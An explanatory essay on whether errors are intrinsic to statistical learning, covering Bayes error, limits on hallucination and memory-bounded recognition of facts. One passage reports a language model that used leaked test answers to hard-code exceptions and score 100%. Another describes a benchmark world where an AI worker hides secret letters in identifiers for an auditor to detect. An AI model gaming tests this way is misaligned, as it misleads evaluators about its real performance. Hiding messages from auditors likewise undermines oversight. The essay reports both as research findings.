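# Are errors intrinsic to AI methods based on statistical association?

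## What does it mean to call errors intrinsic to learning from statistical association?

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from examples rather than from instructions that a person wrote out. They include language models, which produce text, and many of the systems that sort photographs, forecast the weather or flag suspicious card payments. They learn statistical associations, which are regularities in the data, such as two things tending to occur together, that help with prediction even when nobody has stated a rule or a model of causes. These systems make mistakes, and many writers hold that they always will because of the way they learn. Writers usually call such errors "intrinsic", but the word covers at least five different claims, some of which have nothing to do with association.

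### How a system learns from examples

*The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) introduces the subject with a program that sorts pictures into "cat" and "non-cat". Developers start with a large collection of correctly labeled pictures. The program turns a picture into numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called parameters, and adds up the results. After many layers of such sums, it outputs a probability, such as 97% for "cat". At the start, the parameters hold no information about cats, so the output is useless.

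A loss function then scores each output against its label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct label. If the picture does show a cat, an output of 97% gives a loss of about 0.03 and an output of 3% gives a loss of about 3.5. The training procedure, called gradient descent, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, moves all the parameters a little in that direction, and repeats this many times. If θ stands for the parameters and L(θ) for the average loss over the examples, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction of steepest increase and η is a small step size. The program never receives a definition of a cat, and it labels a new picture by applying whatever combinations of features went with the label "cat" in the collection.

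A language model learns by the same procedure, but the label is the next word in a stretch of text (strictly the next token, a word or a piece of one), so the text supplies its own labels. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is low when the actual next token had a high probability. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) writes this as one mapping g applied repeatedly, first to x, then to x together with the first output, and so on. Next-token training is the first stage, called pretraining, and later stages reward whole answers that score well with human raters or by some other test. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that ordinary text carries no "true" or "false" labels,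 so in pretraining the model gets plenty of fluent language but no examples marked as invalid.

A programmer can write the rule for leap years directly: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. A program containing that rule is right about every year of the Gregorian calendar, and anyone who knows the calendar can confirm this by reading it. Another program might instead learn from a list of the years 1901 to 2099, each labeled "leap" or "common". Every year divisible by 4 in that list is a leap year, including 2000, so a program that learns this pattern will make no errors on the list but will get 2100 wrong. Writing rules by hand doesn't prevent such errors, since a programmer in a hurry could type the same short rule, but a colleague could read that rule and check it against the definition of a leap year. In the learned program, the pattern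 is spread across the parameters, and the list was the only stand-in for the definition.

### Error rates and unanswered questions

An error here is an output that is wrong by some stated standard, such as the calendar. An error rate is the share of cases from a stated source in which the output is wrong. People often leave out the source, which causes much confusion, because the same program can have different error rates on different sources. For example, the program that identifies leap years by divisibility by four has an error rate of zero on the years 1901 to 2099. On the years 2001 to 2400 it is wrong three times in 400, or 0.75%, and on the century years 2100, 2200, 2300 and 2400 it is wrong 75% of the time.

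A system's training distribution is the source of its training examples, together with their frequencies. A low error rate on that source guarantees little about the error rate on any other, so the claim that a model is wrong 10% of the time is incomplete unless it specifies the source of the examples used to measure it. Tests of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks, usually with a language model at the centre) have the same problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulties among the things that change how agents rank.

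The language model error that gets the most attention is hallucination, a plausible but false statement that the model presents as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) divides all the plausible texts a model might produce into valid texts and errors, and defines the model's error rate as the probability that a text it produces is an error. A reply of "I don't know" counts as valid.

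Such a reply is an abstention, not a false answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Among the best models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. So anyone who calls errors unavoidable has to specify whether the system may abstain.

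A system needs a measure of its confidence to decide when not to answer. The relevant property of that measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the standard example of a calibrated forecaster: when the forecast is a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a forecaster who announces 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Calibration makes it possible to choose a confidence threshold for answering. If a well-calibrated system answers only when its confidence is above 90%, fewer than one in ten of its answers should be false. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats calibration as independent of raw capability,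 so a more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated.

### Where the claim comes from

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, Turing (1947) addressed an objection to machine intelligence that rests on logic rather than statistics. For certain systems of logic, no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable. According to the objection, a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to give an answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision in the end.

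In the text reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Turing replied with a plea for "fair play". He suggested that the machine could be made to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, he argued, and their colleagues give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine might show if it made no pretence at infallibility. Although the same lecture calls for a machine that can learn from experience, the difficulty he was answering arises just as much for a machine that follows hand-written instructions. His remark is therefore poor evidence that learning from examples causes errors.

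The criticism of association itself came from cognitive science. In a 1988 passage that Rothschild quotes, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn complained that neural network researchers treat learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". They argued that a learner sensitive only to frequencies would miss the systematic rules that much human thought requires. Judea Pearl later made a similar complaint, that deep learning is curve fitting.

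The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the claim its plainest modern form in August 2024. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, they wrote that for systems based on statistical learning perfect accuracy is "intrinsically hard to achieve". Their subject was the distance between capability and reliability. A system that does a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of it, they argued, but the techniques that reach 90% are unlikely to reach 100%. Nobody minds this in ad targeting or weather forecasting, where it is enough to beat the previous best. A travel agent that books the right destination nine times in ten is another matter. They offered no proof, and "hard" is a weaker word than "impossible". They also called it an open question whether anyone can build deterministic systems out of random components.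 (Determinism would not be enough anyway: the leap-year program gives the same wrong answer about 2100 every time.)

*Statistical Inference and (In)correctness*, a 2026 post from the Citizens and Technology Lab, goes further. It describes the output of statistical models as "a little bit wrong most of the time" and occasionally badly wrong, and argues that this is because such output gives the best average result. That claim is not true in general. The full leap-year rule also has the best possible average result, and it is never wrong. A model can have both a low average loss and a perfect record if some setting of its parameters is right in every case. The post does not address the separate question of whether training finds such a setting.

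Rothschild's paper argues that one gradual, error-driven mechanism lies behind language models, image generators and game-playing programs. He thinks this supports a modest version of associationism, the old theory that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. In his view, the objection that such a mechanism is too weak for serious thought has nearly collapsed. His argument defends what association can achieve, but a very capable system may still be unreliable. He also grants that, although the slow adjustment of parameters in training is associative, what it produces "is not itself associationist". When a trained model works through a problem step by step, the process looks more like reasoning than like conditioning. He adds that much depends on the design of the network. If he is right, we can't infer how a system must fail just from how it learned.

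### Five meanings of "intrinsic"

OpenAI holds both that accuracy will never reach 100% and that hallucinations are not inevitable. These claims are compatible because a model can abstain from answering. Much of the dispute likewise involves claims that only seem to conflict. When someone calls an error intrinsic, it helps to ask whether it would remain if a different method did the same job with the same information, and whether it would remain if the system had more data of the same kind.

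| What forces the error | Example | Under a different method? | With more data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task: the information given does not settle the answer | Telling a pet's birthday from its photograph | Remains, whatever the method | Remains |
| Finite data: there is an answer, but the examples leave it open | A person's birthday that no training text mentions | Remains for any method confined to the same examples, unless its starting assumptions happen to fit the missing case | Goes away once the data cover the case |
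| The limits of computation | Sorting all formulas of certain logics into provable and unprovable | Remains for every program, hand-written ones included | Remains |
| The aim of being right on average | A building on a flood plain, a rare case among existing designs | May go away if the method aims at a correct output on every possible input (exact learning) | Usually shrinks, with no guarantee of vanishing |
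| Generating answers step by step | A wrong figure early in a long calculation | May go away if the method can return and correct earlier steps | Rarer at each step, but later steps still build on earlier ones |

The pet photographs are OpenAI's example, and the flood plain is the Citizens and Technology Lab's. Statisticians call the floor in the top row Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any method can reach on a task with the information it has. An argument that errors come from the task or from the limits of computation can be sound without giving a reason to prefer some other method to learning from association, because every other method has the same problem.

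A single mistake can have more than one of these causes. The leap-year program fails on 2100 because its finite list of years contained no exception to the divisible-by-four rule. If the list included 1900, it would contain an exception, but the rule would still be right about 199 of the 200 years. A training procedure that optimizes only average accuracy may leave that one error uncorrected, in which case the program would fail on 2100 because of its training objective rather than its limited data.

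"Errors will always remain" is also ambiguous about the error rate. It may mean that the rate never reaches zero, or that it cannot fall below some fixed positive number, such as 1%. The second claim is much stronger. A series of systems with error rates of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on never reaches zero, but it eventually falls below any positive number. The error rate can approach zero even if the number of errors is infinite. For example, a program that fails only on powers of ten fails infinitely often, but it fails just seven times in the first million numbers, and the share of failures approaches zero as the range grows.

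This distinction explains how two results that Xu reviews can both be true. One is a proof from the theory of computation that any language model will make infinitely many errors in some possible world. The other, by Suzuki and colleagues, is that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, given good enough data and suitable algorithms. They are compatible because infinitely many errors can still be a tiny fraction of all answers. Guessing the toss of a fair coin is different, because the error rate stays at one half whatever anyone does. A fixed minimum error rate like that gives a company a reason not to use a model for the task. If the rate can approach zero but never reach it, the company still has to consider how many questions the model will answer. At one error in a million, a service that answers a billion questions a day gives a thousand wrong answers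 daily.

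## How much error does the task itself force on any method?

Most tasks are more predictable than a coin toss, but many still have a minimum error rate above zero, which anyone who knows the relevant probabilities can calculate.

### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose a clinic sees two illnesses, A and B, equally often, and records only whether the patient has a fever. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with A and 30% of patients with B. Out of 1,000 patients, 400 have A with a fever, 100 have A without one, 150 have B with a fever and 350 have B without one. The best rule is to diagnose A when there is a fever and B when there isn't. It misdiagnoses 150 + 100 = 250 patients, or 25%. A rule based only on fever cannot tell the 550 feverish patients apart, and diagnosing B for all of them would produce 400 errors instead of 150. Choosing between A and B at random would, on average, produce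 a number in between.

The same reasoning works for any task with two possible answers, 0 and 1. Let x be the information given and η(x) the probability that the right answer is 1 when the information is x. Answering 1 is then wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and answering 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The best anyone can do at x is to accept the smaller of these two risks. Averaging over all cases gives the Bayes error:

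Err* = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}]

With more than two classes, the lowest possible error rate is 1 minus the average probability of the most likely class. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that the expression for two classes contains no classifier. It depends only on how the cases and their answers occur in the world.

Suppose the clinic also records whether each patient has a rash. A rash occurs in 90% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B, and is independent of fever within each illness.

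| Signs | Patients with A | Patients with B | Best diagnosis | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and rash | 360 | 30 | A | 30 |
| Fever only | 40 | 120 | B | 40 |
| Rash only | 90 | 70 | A | 70 |
| Neither | 10 | 280 | B | 10 |

The minimum is now 150 errors in 1,000, or 15%. The patients and their illnesses are the same, and only the information has changed. The Bayes error therefore depends on both the task and the information supplied for it.

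Once the clinic knows about the rash, fever no longer affects the diagnosis, but it still affects how confident the clinic should be. With a rash and a fever, the probability of A is 92%, and with a rash alone it is 56%. If the clinic declined to diagnose the 160 patients with only a rash, it would make 80 errors among the other 840, or 9.5%. So the 15% floor applies to a system that has to diagnose every patient.

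*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial worlds in which such floors can be calculated exactly. In one, a fixed rule decides whether a company defaults on its debts, using facts about the company and an adjustment hidden from every predictor. When a memo gives all eight of the company's relevant characteristics, the Bayes error is 2.6%. Leaving out its cash reserves raises this to 10.8%, and leaving out its upcoming loan repayments as well raises it to 16.7%. With all eight characteristics and no hidden adjustment, the Bayes error is zero.

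A task with a low floor can still be hard. Dai and colleagues tested methods on loan defaults and on the acceptance of scientific papers. With 50 training examples, the methods fell furthest short of the best possible accuracy when the floor was lowest. Predictions can also be useless even when the floor is low. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) explains that if one class is very rare, a program that always names the common one has a near-zero error rate but has learned nothing. For a disease that affects one person in 1,000, telling everyone that they are healthy is wrong only 0.1% of the time.

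### Overlapping classes and the argument about health care

The complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson has used a limit of this kind to argue that AI will always make errors in medicine. The technical part is in *The Art of Misclassification* (2025), which he wrote with Franco, Febres and others. They define a limit on accuracy, which they call classificability, as 1 minus a normalised entropy (a measure of how mixed the classes are at each point in the data). They choose the normalisation so that the entropy at a point equals 1 minus the probability of the most likely class there. Averaged over the data, their limit therefore equals 1 minus the Bayes error, which was already a familiar quantity.

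Their simplest example has one measurement between 0 and 1. As it rises, one class becomes more common and the other rarer. No classifier can exceed 75% accuracy in this example. A large neural network and an unrestricted random forest (a collection of decision trees) did worse than smaller versions of the same methods, even with plenty of data. On real datasets from health care, ecology, economics and other fields, the estimated limit was usually close to the accuracy of the best of four standard classifiers.

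On several datasets, however, classifiers made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which could not happen in the long run if the estimate were correct. Franco and colleagues explain one such case. In a dataset of car evaluations, six attributes completely determine the label, and a tiny decision tree can learn the rule, so the true minimum is zero. But their method compares each car with its neighbours, and with so few examples those neighbours often belong to other classes, so the method reported an overlap between classes that did not exist.

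In an article for The Conversation (2025, republished by Stuff), Gershenson describes an attempt to predict which students at a Mexican university would graduate on time, using more than half a million student records. The best algorithms were about 80% accurate. Many students had the same grades, age, socioeconomic status and other attributes, yet some finished on time and some did not. He points out that different diseases can also share symptoms, and concludes that overlaps in health care data would prevent AI from being error-free. He suggests that human supervision may always be necessary.

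The argument is right that some error is unavoidable with the student records. If two students have identical records and only one graduates on time, any fixed rule based on those records alone will be wrong about one of them. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help. But the 20% error rate is just the best that several algorithms achieved, so the lowest possible rate could be well below it. Counting how often students with identical records have different outcomes would give an estimate of that lowest rate.

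The conclusion about AI does not follow. Shared symptoms limit only a diagnosis based on those symptoms, and a clinic can order a blood test. In Gershenson's own example, a program given only a dog's age, weight and height may confuse an Alaskan malamute with a Doberman, but a photograph would distinguish them. The limit applies equally to a university registrar who has only the same records, or a doctor who has only the same list of symptoms. Human supervision can reduce error below that limit only if the human has information the program lacks. A doctor who can examine and question the patient often does, but that advantage comes from access to information, which a program could also be given.

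Predictions about the future are a better case for permanent error in medicine. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, list random mutation among the processes that may be irreducibly unpredictable. Some test might reveal a patient's current illness, but no test today can reveal a mutation that hasn't happened yet. They argue that bigger models and more data can bring predictions up to the limit set by current measurements, but only new kinds of measurement can raise that limit, and these can be expensive. In weather forecasting, sensors with ten times the resolution would extend predictions by only three to five days. They also list scarce data and limited computation, but these are problems for particular methods and not part of the Bayes error.

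### Estimating the floor when nobody knows the probabilities

In the clinic example, we knew how often each illness causes each sign. Real datasets usually contain one label per case, which does not show how likely the other label was. Researchers therefore have to estimate the lowest possible error rate, and their estimates are often poor.

One approach compares each case with its nearest neighbour. With unlimited data, the neighbour would have practically the same η, so the two labels would differ with probability 2η(1 − η). This is between one and two times the smaller of η and 1 − η, so the rate of disagreement gives a range for the Bayes error. In a finite dataset, the neighbours are further away and disagree more often, which can push the estimate up. Dai and colleagues found that even with 4,000 cases, the estimated range often lay entirely above the true value. In *Bayes Error Rate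 Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) ran at least 2,500 simulations per scenario. Keeping 95% of the estimates within a band five percentage points wide required at least 1,000 cases per class, and 2,500 per class with only four features, whereas medical records have many more features.

Ishida and colleagues proposed estimating the minimum error more directly, by asking experts for the probability of each of the two possible answers and averaging the smaller probability across cases. If a doctor puts the chance of disease at 90% for one patient and 40% for another, the values to average are 10% and 40%. With 10,000 cases, their bound puts the estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, if the experts' probabilities are exactly right.

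Disagreement among human labelers can overstate the error that a task forces on any method. In CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labeled each of 10,000 small photographs, and the share of people who chose a label serves as its probability. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used these shares to estimate the minimum possible error in separating animals from other things. Their estimate was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing image classifier. They attribute this to the way people labeled the pictures. The original dataset took its labels from internet searches for full-size images, whereas the later volunteers saw only shrunken versions. The volunteers' disagreement therefore measured how hard the pictures were for them, and the classifier could evidently extract more information from the pictures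 than they could.

Calibration alone does not fix this, just as it did not make the forecaster who announces 30% every day useful. Ushio and colleagues point out that if two classes are equally common and anyone could tell them apart, an expert who always says "50%" is calibrated, but the method would estimate a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero. They prove that a standard correction gives the right answer with enough data, as long as the experts rank the cases correctly.

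Estimates of how much error is unavoidable can vary widely with the estimator. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates this share for one classifier that assigns emotions to texts. The result ranges from 38% to 103% of the classifier's error, depending on the estimator, and a figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible one. The paper's own conclusion is a conservative minimum of about a third. I would treat any single published figure for the unavoidable error on a real task as a rough indication.

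Wrong labels also change the apparent floor. If a share ν of the labels is flipped at random, with ν below one half, the apparent floor becomes Err*(1 − 2ν) + ν. If 10% of the diagnoses in the clinic's records are wrong in this way, the floor measured against those records rises from 15% to 22%, although the best rule is still wrong about only 15% of the patients. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) uses this effect to test estimators by adding known amounts of label noise to real datasets and checking whether the estimates follow the expected rise.

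Real labeling mistakes are less evenly spread than random flips. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) notes that human labelers typically make more mistakes on classes that are hard to tell apart. Mistakes can also hide the minimum error that a task forces on any method. If every doctor misreads the same finding in the same way, their labels will agree perfectly, and a program can match all of them while being wrong about the patients.

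### A ceiling for generated text

A diagnosis is a choice from a short list, but a language model can produce any of an enormous number of texts. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, extends the idea of a task-imposed limit to such outputs with a "reliability ceiling":

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

X is the input, such as a prompt, and Y is the target output. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target before seeing the input, measured in bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is how much seeing the input reduces that uncertainty. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains. So R* is the share of the uncertainty that the input removes. It is 1 if the input fully determines the output and 0 if the input is irrelevant.

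Majumdar's proof uses the fact that a model gets information about the target only from its input. Processing the input cannot add to that information, so the output contains at most I(X;Y), the information the input carries about the target. This limit holds for every architecture and model size.

R* is not a maximum accuracy, however. In the clinic, H(Y) is one bit because the illnesses are equally common. By my calculation, R* is 0.19 with fever alone, where the best accuracy is 75%, and 0.50 with both signs, where the best accuracy is 85%. With the rash alone R* is 0.40, so adding fever raises R* without preventing any errors. A program that always named the wrong illness would score 1 on this measure, since anyone could recover the right answer by reversing its output. Majumdar derives a separate lower bound on the probability of failure, but it is uninformative for nearly deterministic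 tasks, and in the clinic it is below zero.

The more useful part of the paper is its division of the missing share, 1 − R*, into two gaps. The resolvable gap, δ_r, comes from information that exists but is absent from the input, such as a company's existing code or a fact in a database. Supplying it, for instance by retrieving documents, can close this gap. The subjective gap, δ_u, comes from matters with no fixed answer, such as a reader's taste, and no added context can close it. This gives three kinds of task:

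| Kind of task | Resolvable gap | Subjective gap | Majumdar's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | None | None | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | Some | None | Factual questions, code with an unclear specification, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | Possibly some | Some | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

Majumdar puts medical diagnosis in the middle row because more tests can help, which is the opposite of Gershenson's conclusion. I think Majumdar is right in principle, although the test needed may not exist yet or may be too dangerous. But the scheme has no obvious place for chance. The result of tomorrow's coin toss is not a matter of taste, yet nobody can add it to today's prompt. Predictions about a patient's future can likewise depend on chance events that nobody can know in advance.

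The bottom row also needs care, because a gap there is not necessarily an error. Two good poems can answer the same request, and a model that writes one has not failed just because the reference answer was the other. Majumdar makes a similar allowance for code, where many programs can meet the same specification and all count as correct. If we allowed the same for poems, much of the supposed unreliability would disappear, leaving the difficulty of judging whether an output is good.

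### The same floor for people and hand-written rules

The derivation of the Bayes error doesn't depend on where a rule comes from, so the minimum error rate is the same for a doctor, a hand-written checklist and a neural network with the same information about the same patients.

In one of Dai and colleagues' artificial worlds, an AI worker files reports with random 16-letter identifiers. In half of the cases, it hides a secret letter in the identifier, at a position that depends on the type of report. An auditor who knows the secret letter has to say whether the worker hid it. After seeing 50 labeled examples, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a short Python program that checks the right position for the letter. The program's expected accuracy was 98.1%, the highest possible on those cases, even for a human expert who knew exactly how the scheme worked. It fails when the worker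 hid nothing but the random letter at that position happens to match. This occurs in one in 26 of the cases where nothing was hidden, or about 1.9% of all cases.

Another of Luna's programs scored 100% on its test because Luna had access to the test answers in that experiment, and the program stored the eleven innocent matches as exceptions. Measured against the true probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.2%, below the 98.2% possible on those cases. A perfect score can therefore be a warning sign when a task has a known minimum error rate.

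For many tasks, the lowest possible error is zero. The question "What is 17 × 24?" determines the answer, 408, so η is either 0 or 1 and the smaller of the two risks is zero. The same is true of deciding whether 2100 is a leap year or whether a formal proof follows the rules. When a language model gets such a question wrong, the cause must be something other than the task.

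## Must a model trained on finite data state falsehoods?

Someone with the right records can state a person's date of birth without error, but a language model has only its training text, which may never mention that person. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that simply imitates its training text will then state falsehoods, and they calculate roughly how often. They assume that the text contains no errors, so bad data cannot explain the falsehoods.

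### From recognizing errors to producing them

The proof links two tasks, recognizing valid statements and producing them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a recognition test in which half of the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can serve as the classifier without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. A text counts as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible texts that are errors, and as rejected otherwise.

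Theorem 1 holds for any language model:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model produces is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|. T is the set of accepted texts, p̂(T) is the probability that the model produces one of them, and p(T) is the probability that the training distribution does.

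On the test, the model can wrongly accept an error or reject a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces any error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Because the training distribution contains only valid texts, the total probability it gives to rejected texts is twice the share of the test that consists of wrongly rejected valid texts. The total probability the model gives to rejected texts is at most δ lower. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, because the model gives each rejected text a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors account for the rest. Adding the bounds for the two kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

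Suppose the training text omits a person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 1/364. The actual rate is 364/365, and both figures round to 99.7%.

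Now suppose the model always replies "I don't know" when asked for this birthday. It makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. The model puts all its probability on a reply that the training distribution never gives here, so δ is now 1 and the bound drops just below zero.

The argument therefore depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this after pretraining. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. The size of δ equals the size of the training loss's slope with respect to s at s = 1. If that slope is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

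They call a small δ a weak form of calibration. δ compares the model's output with the training distribution at a single threshold, which is different from comparing the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything.

Missing facts are only one thing that can make errors hard to recognize, and the theorem applies whatever the cause. Older "trigram" models, for example, predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" by "his mind", but these models made the same prediction for both because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, such a model must be wrong at least half the time. More text would not help, but a model that can use earlier words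 does not have this limitation. Spelling follows patterns that a large model can learn, so misspellings are easy to recognize and models rarely produce them.

### What facts seen only once reveal

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize the ones in its training text. Its error rate then depends on how often it is asked about people whose birthdays are missing from that text. Alan Turing devised what is now called the Good–Turing estimate for this kind of quantity.

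If we remove a random statement from a training set of N statements about birthdays, the removed statement concerns someone absent from the rest exactly when that person appeared only once. The share of statements about people who appear once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If a statement concerns person i with probability p_i, the expected share is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1) and the expected chance is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^N. These differ by at most 1/N.

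Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about 100 celebrities, who are mentioned eight times each, and 200 are about 200 other people, who are mentioned once each. Because 20% of the statements are about people mentioned only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people the text never mentioned. A model that names a date for those people will be right one time in 365, so its overall error rate will be just under 20%.

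The usual summary is that a model errs on 20% of birthdays if 20% of them appear once in the training data. That second 20% is a share of statements, not of people; in this example, two-thirds of the people appear once. The model could memorize those people's birthdays perfectly and make its errors on others. The number of people who appear once is used only to estimate how many others are missing from the data.

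In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of one-off statements, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term is small only when N is very large. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0% with 100 million training examples and 7.7% with one million. With 1,000, the bound is uninformative. The proof also describes a simple calibrated model whose error rate is close to sr. The model memorizes every birthday it has seen and otherwise picks a date at random, abstaining as often as the training distribution does.

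This bound applies to any algorithm that learns from the examples, including one that doesn't use neural networks or association. If the training text never mentions a person, the correct date for that person has no effect on the text, so no algorithm can recover the date from it.

The names of capital cities appear many times in training text, so sr is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. Models seldom get capitals wrong. Publications also usually appear in several places, which should keep sr low, yet models have often invented references to books and articles. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

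An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), proved that a calibrated model hallucinates at about the rate at which its source produces facts absent from the training data. Its setting had no prompts or abstentions. The later theorem adds both and also covers errors with other causes, such as the trigram model's.

### Does producing something new force errors?

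If a model's training text is entirely true, every false statement the model makes must be new. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether, conversely, making new statements leads to making false ones. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Their main assumptions are that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

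Under these assumptions, if there are at least 1,000 unseen statements for every true one, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's new output is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops making new statements.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which suits birthdays but excludes learning any rule that extends to new cases. For example, a model that has learned to multiply can produce a correct product that appears nowhere in its training text. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more new text a model produced, the more of its output failed to read like a review, according to human labels and four language models. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether this result applies to modern language models.

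Another line of theory shows that novelty need not cause lasting errors. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a setting in which an algorithm sees valid strings from an unknown language one at a time and has to produce valid strings it has not seen. They proved that if the candidate languages can be arranged in a list, even an infinite one, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, examine collections too large to list. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection on which some algorithm can achieve that rate but none can do better. The amount of error that novelty causes therefore depends on how far the examples narrow down the possible patterns.

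### Recognizing facts with limited memory

A model with enough memory could avoid inventing birthdays by rejecting every claim that its training text did not contain. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that this strategy fails when the model has too little memory. For simplicity, they assume that the model has seen every fact it should accept and that it should reject everything else.

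A clerk who remembered only the last three digits of each customer's account number would accept every correct number, but also about one wrong number in 1,000. Remembering a fourth digit would cut this to one in 10,000.

Guo and Li prove a general version for facts that follow no pattern and make up a tiny share of all plausible claims. When errors are measured by the usual logarithmic loss, the most memory-efficient way to store the facts gives them all the same high confidence. It gives a fraction q of false claims that same confidence and the rest zero. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. With ten bits per fact, about one false claim in 1,000 can't be distinguished from a fact, and each further bit halves that fraction.

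Under this loss, a model with too little memory does best by giving some false claims exactly the same score as facts, rather than by forgetting some facts or becoming unsure of everything. Abstaining below a confidence threshold therefore cannot remove these false claims without also removing the facts that share their score.

Guo and Li found that small networks that had learned 15,145 random strings of letters gave high confidence to some strings that were not in their training data. The networks stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li then fine-tuned a language model with two billion parameters on 10,000 book numbers (ISBNs) or random 13-digit numbers, and it stored 14% to 22% more than the minimum. Giving the true facts more weight in training increased false recognition.

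They also conclude that a model needs unlimited memory to eliminate false recognition, unless it rejects everything. This is true only as the number of plausible claims grows without limit. An exact list of 10,000 random 13-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per number, or less than 40 kilobytes in total, which is far less than a language model can store. Guo and Li reply that training devotes little of that capacity to isolated facts, because learning grammar and reasoning lowers the loss more. If so, the limit comes from how training uses memory, and a system that looks facts up in an external store can avoid it.

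### Why a model need not hallucinate

Theorem 1 describes base models, the product of pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain where ordinary text would supply an answer, which raises δ and weakens the bound. Kalai and colleagues accept that a non-hallucinating model should therefore be poorly calibrated in their sense. It can still be well calibrated in the everyday sense.

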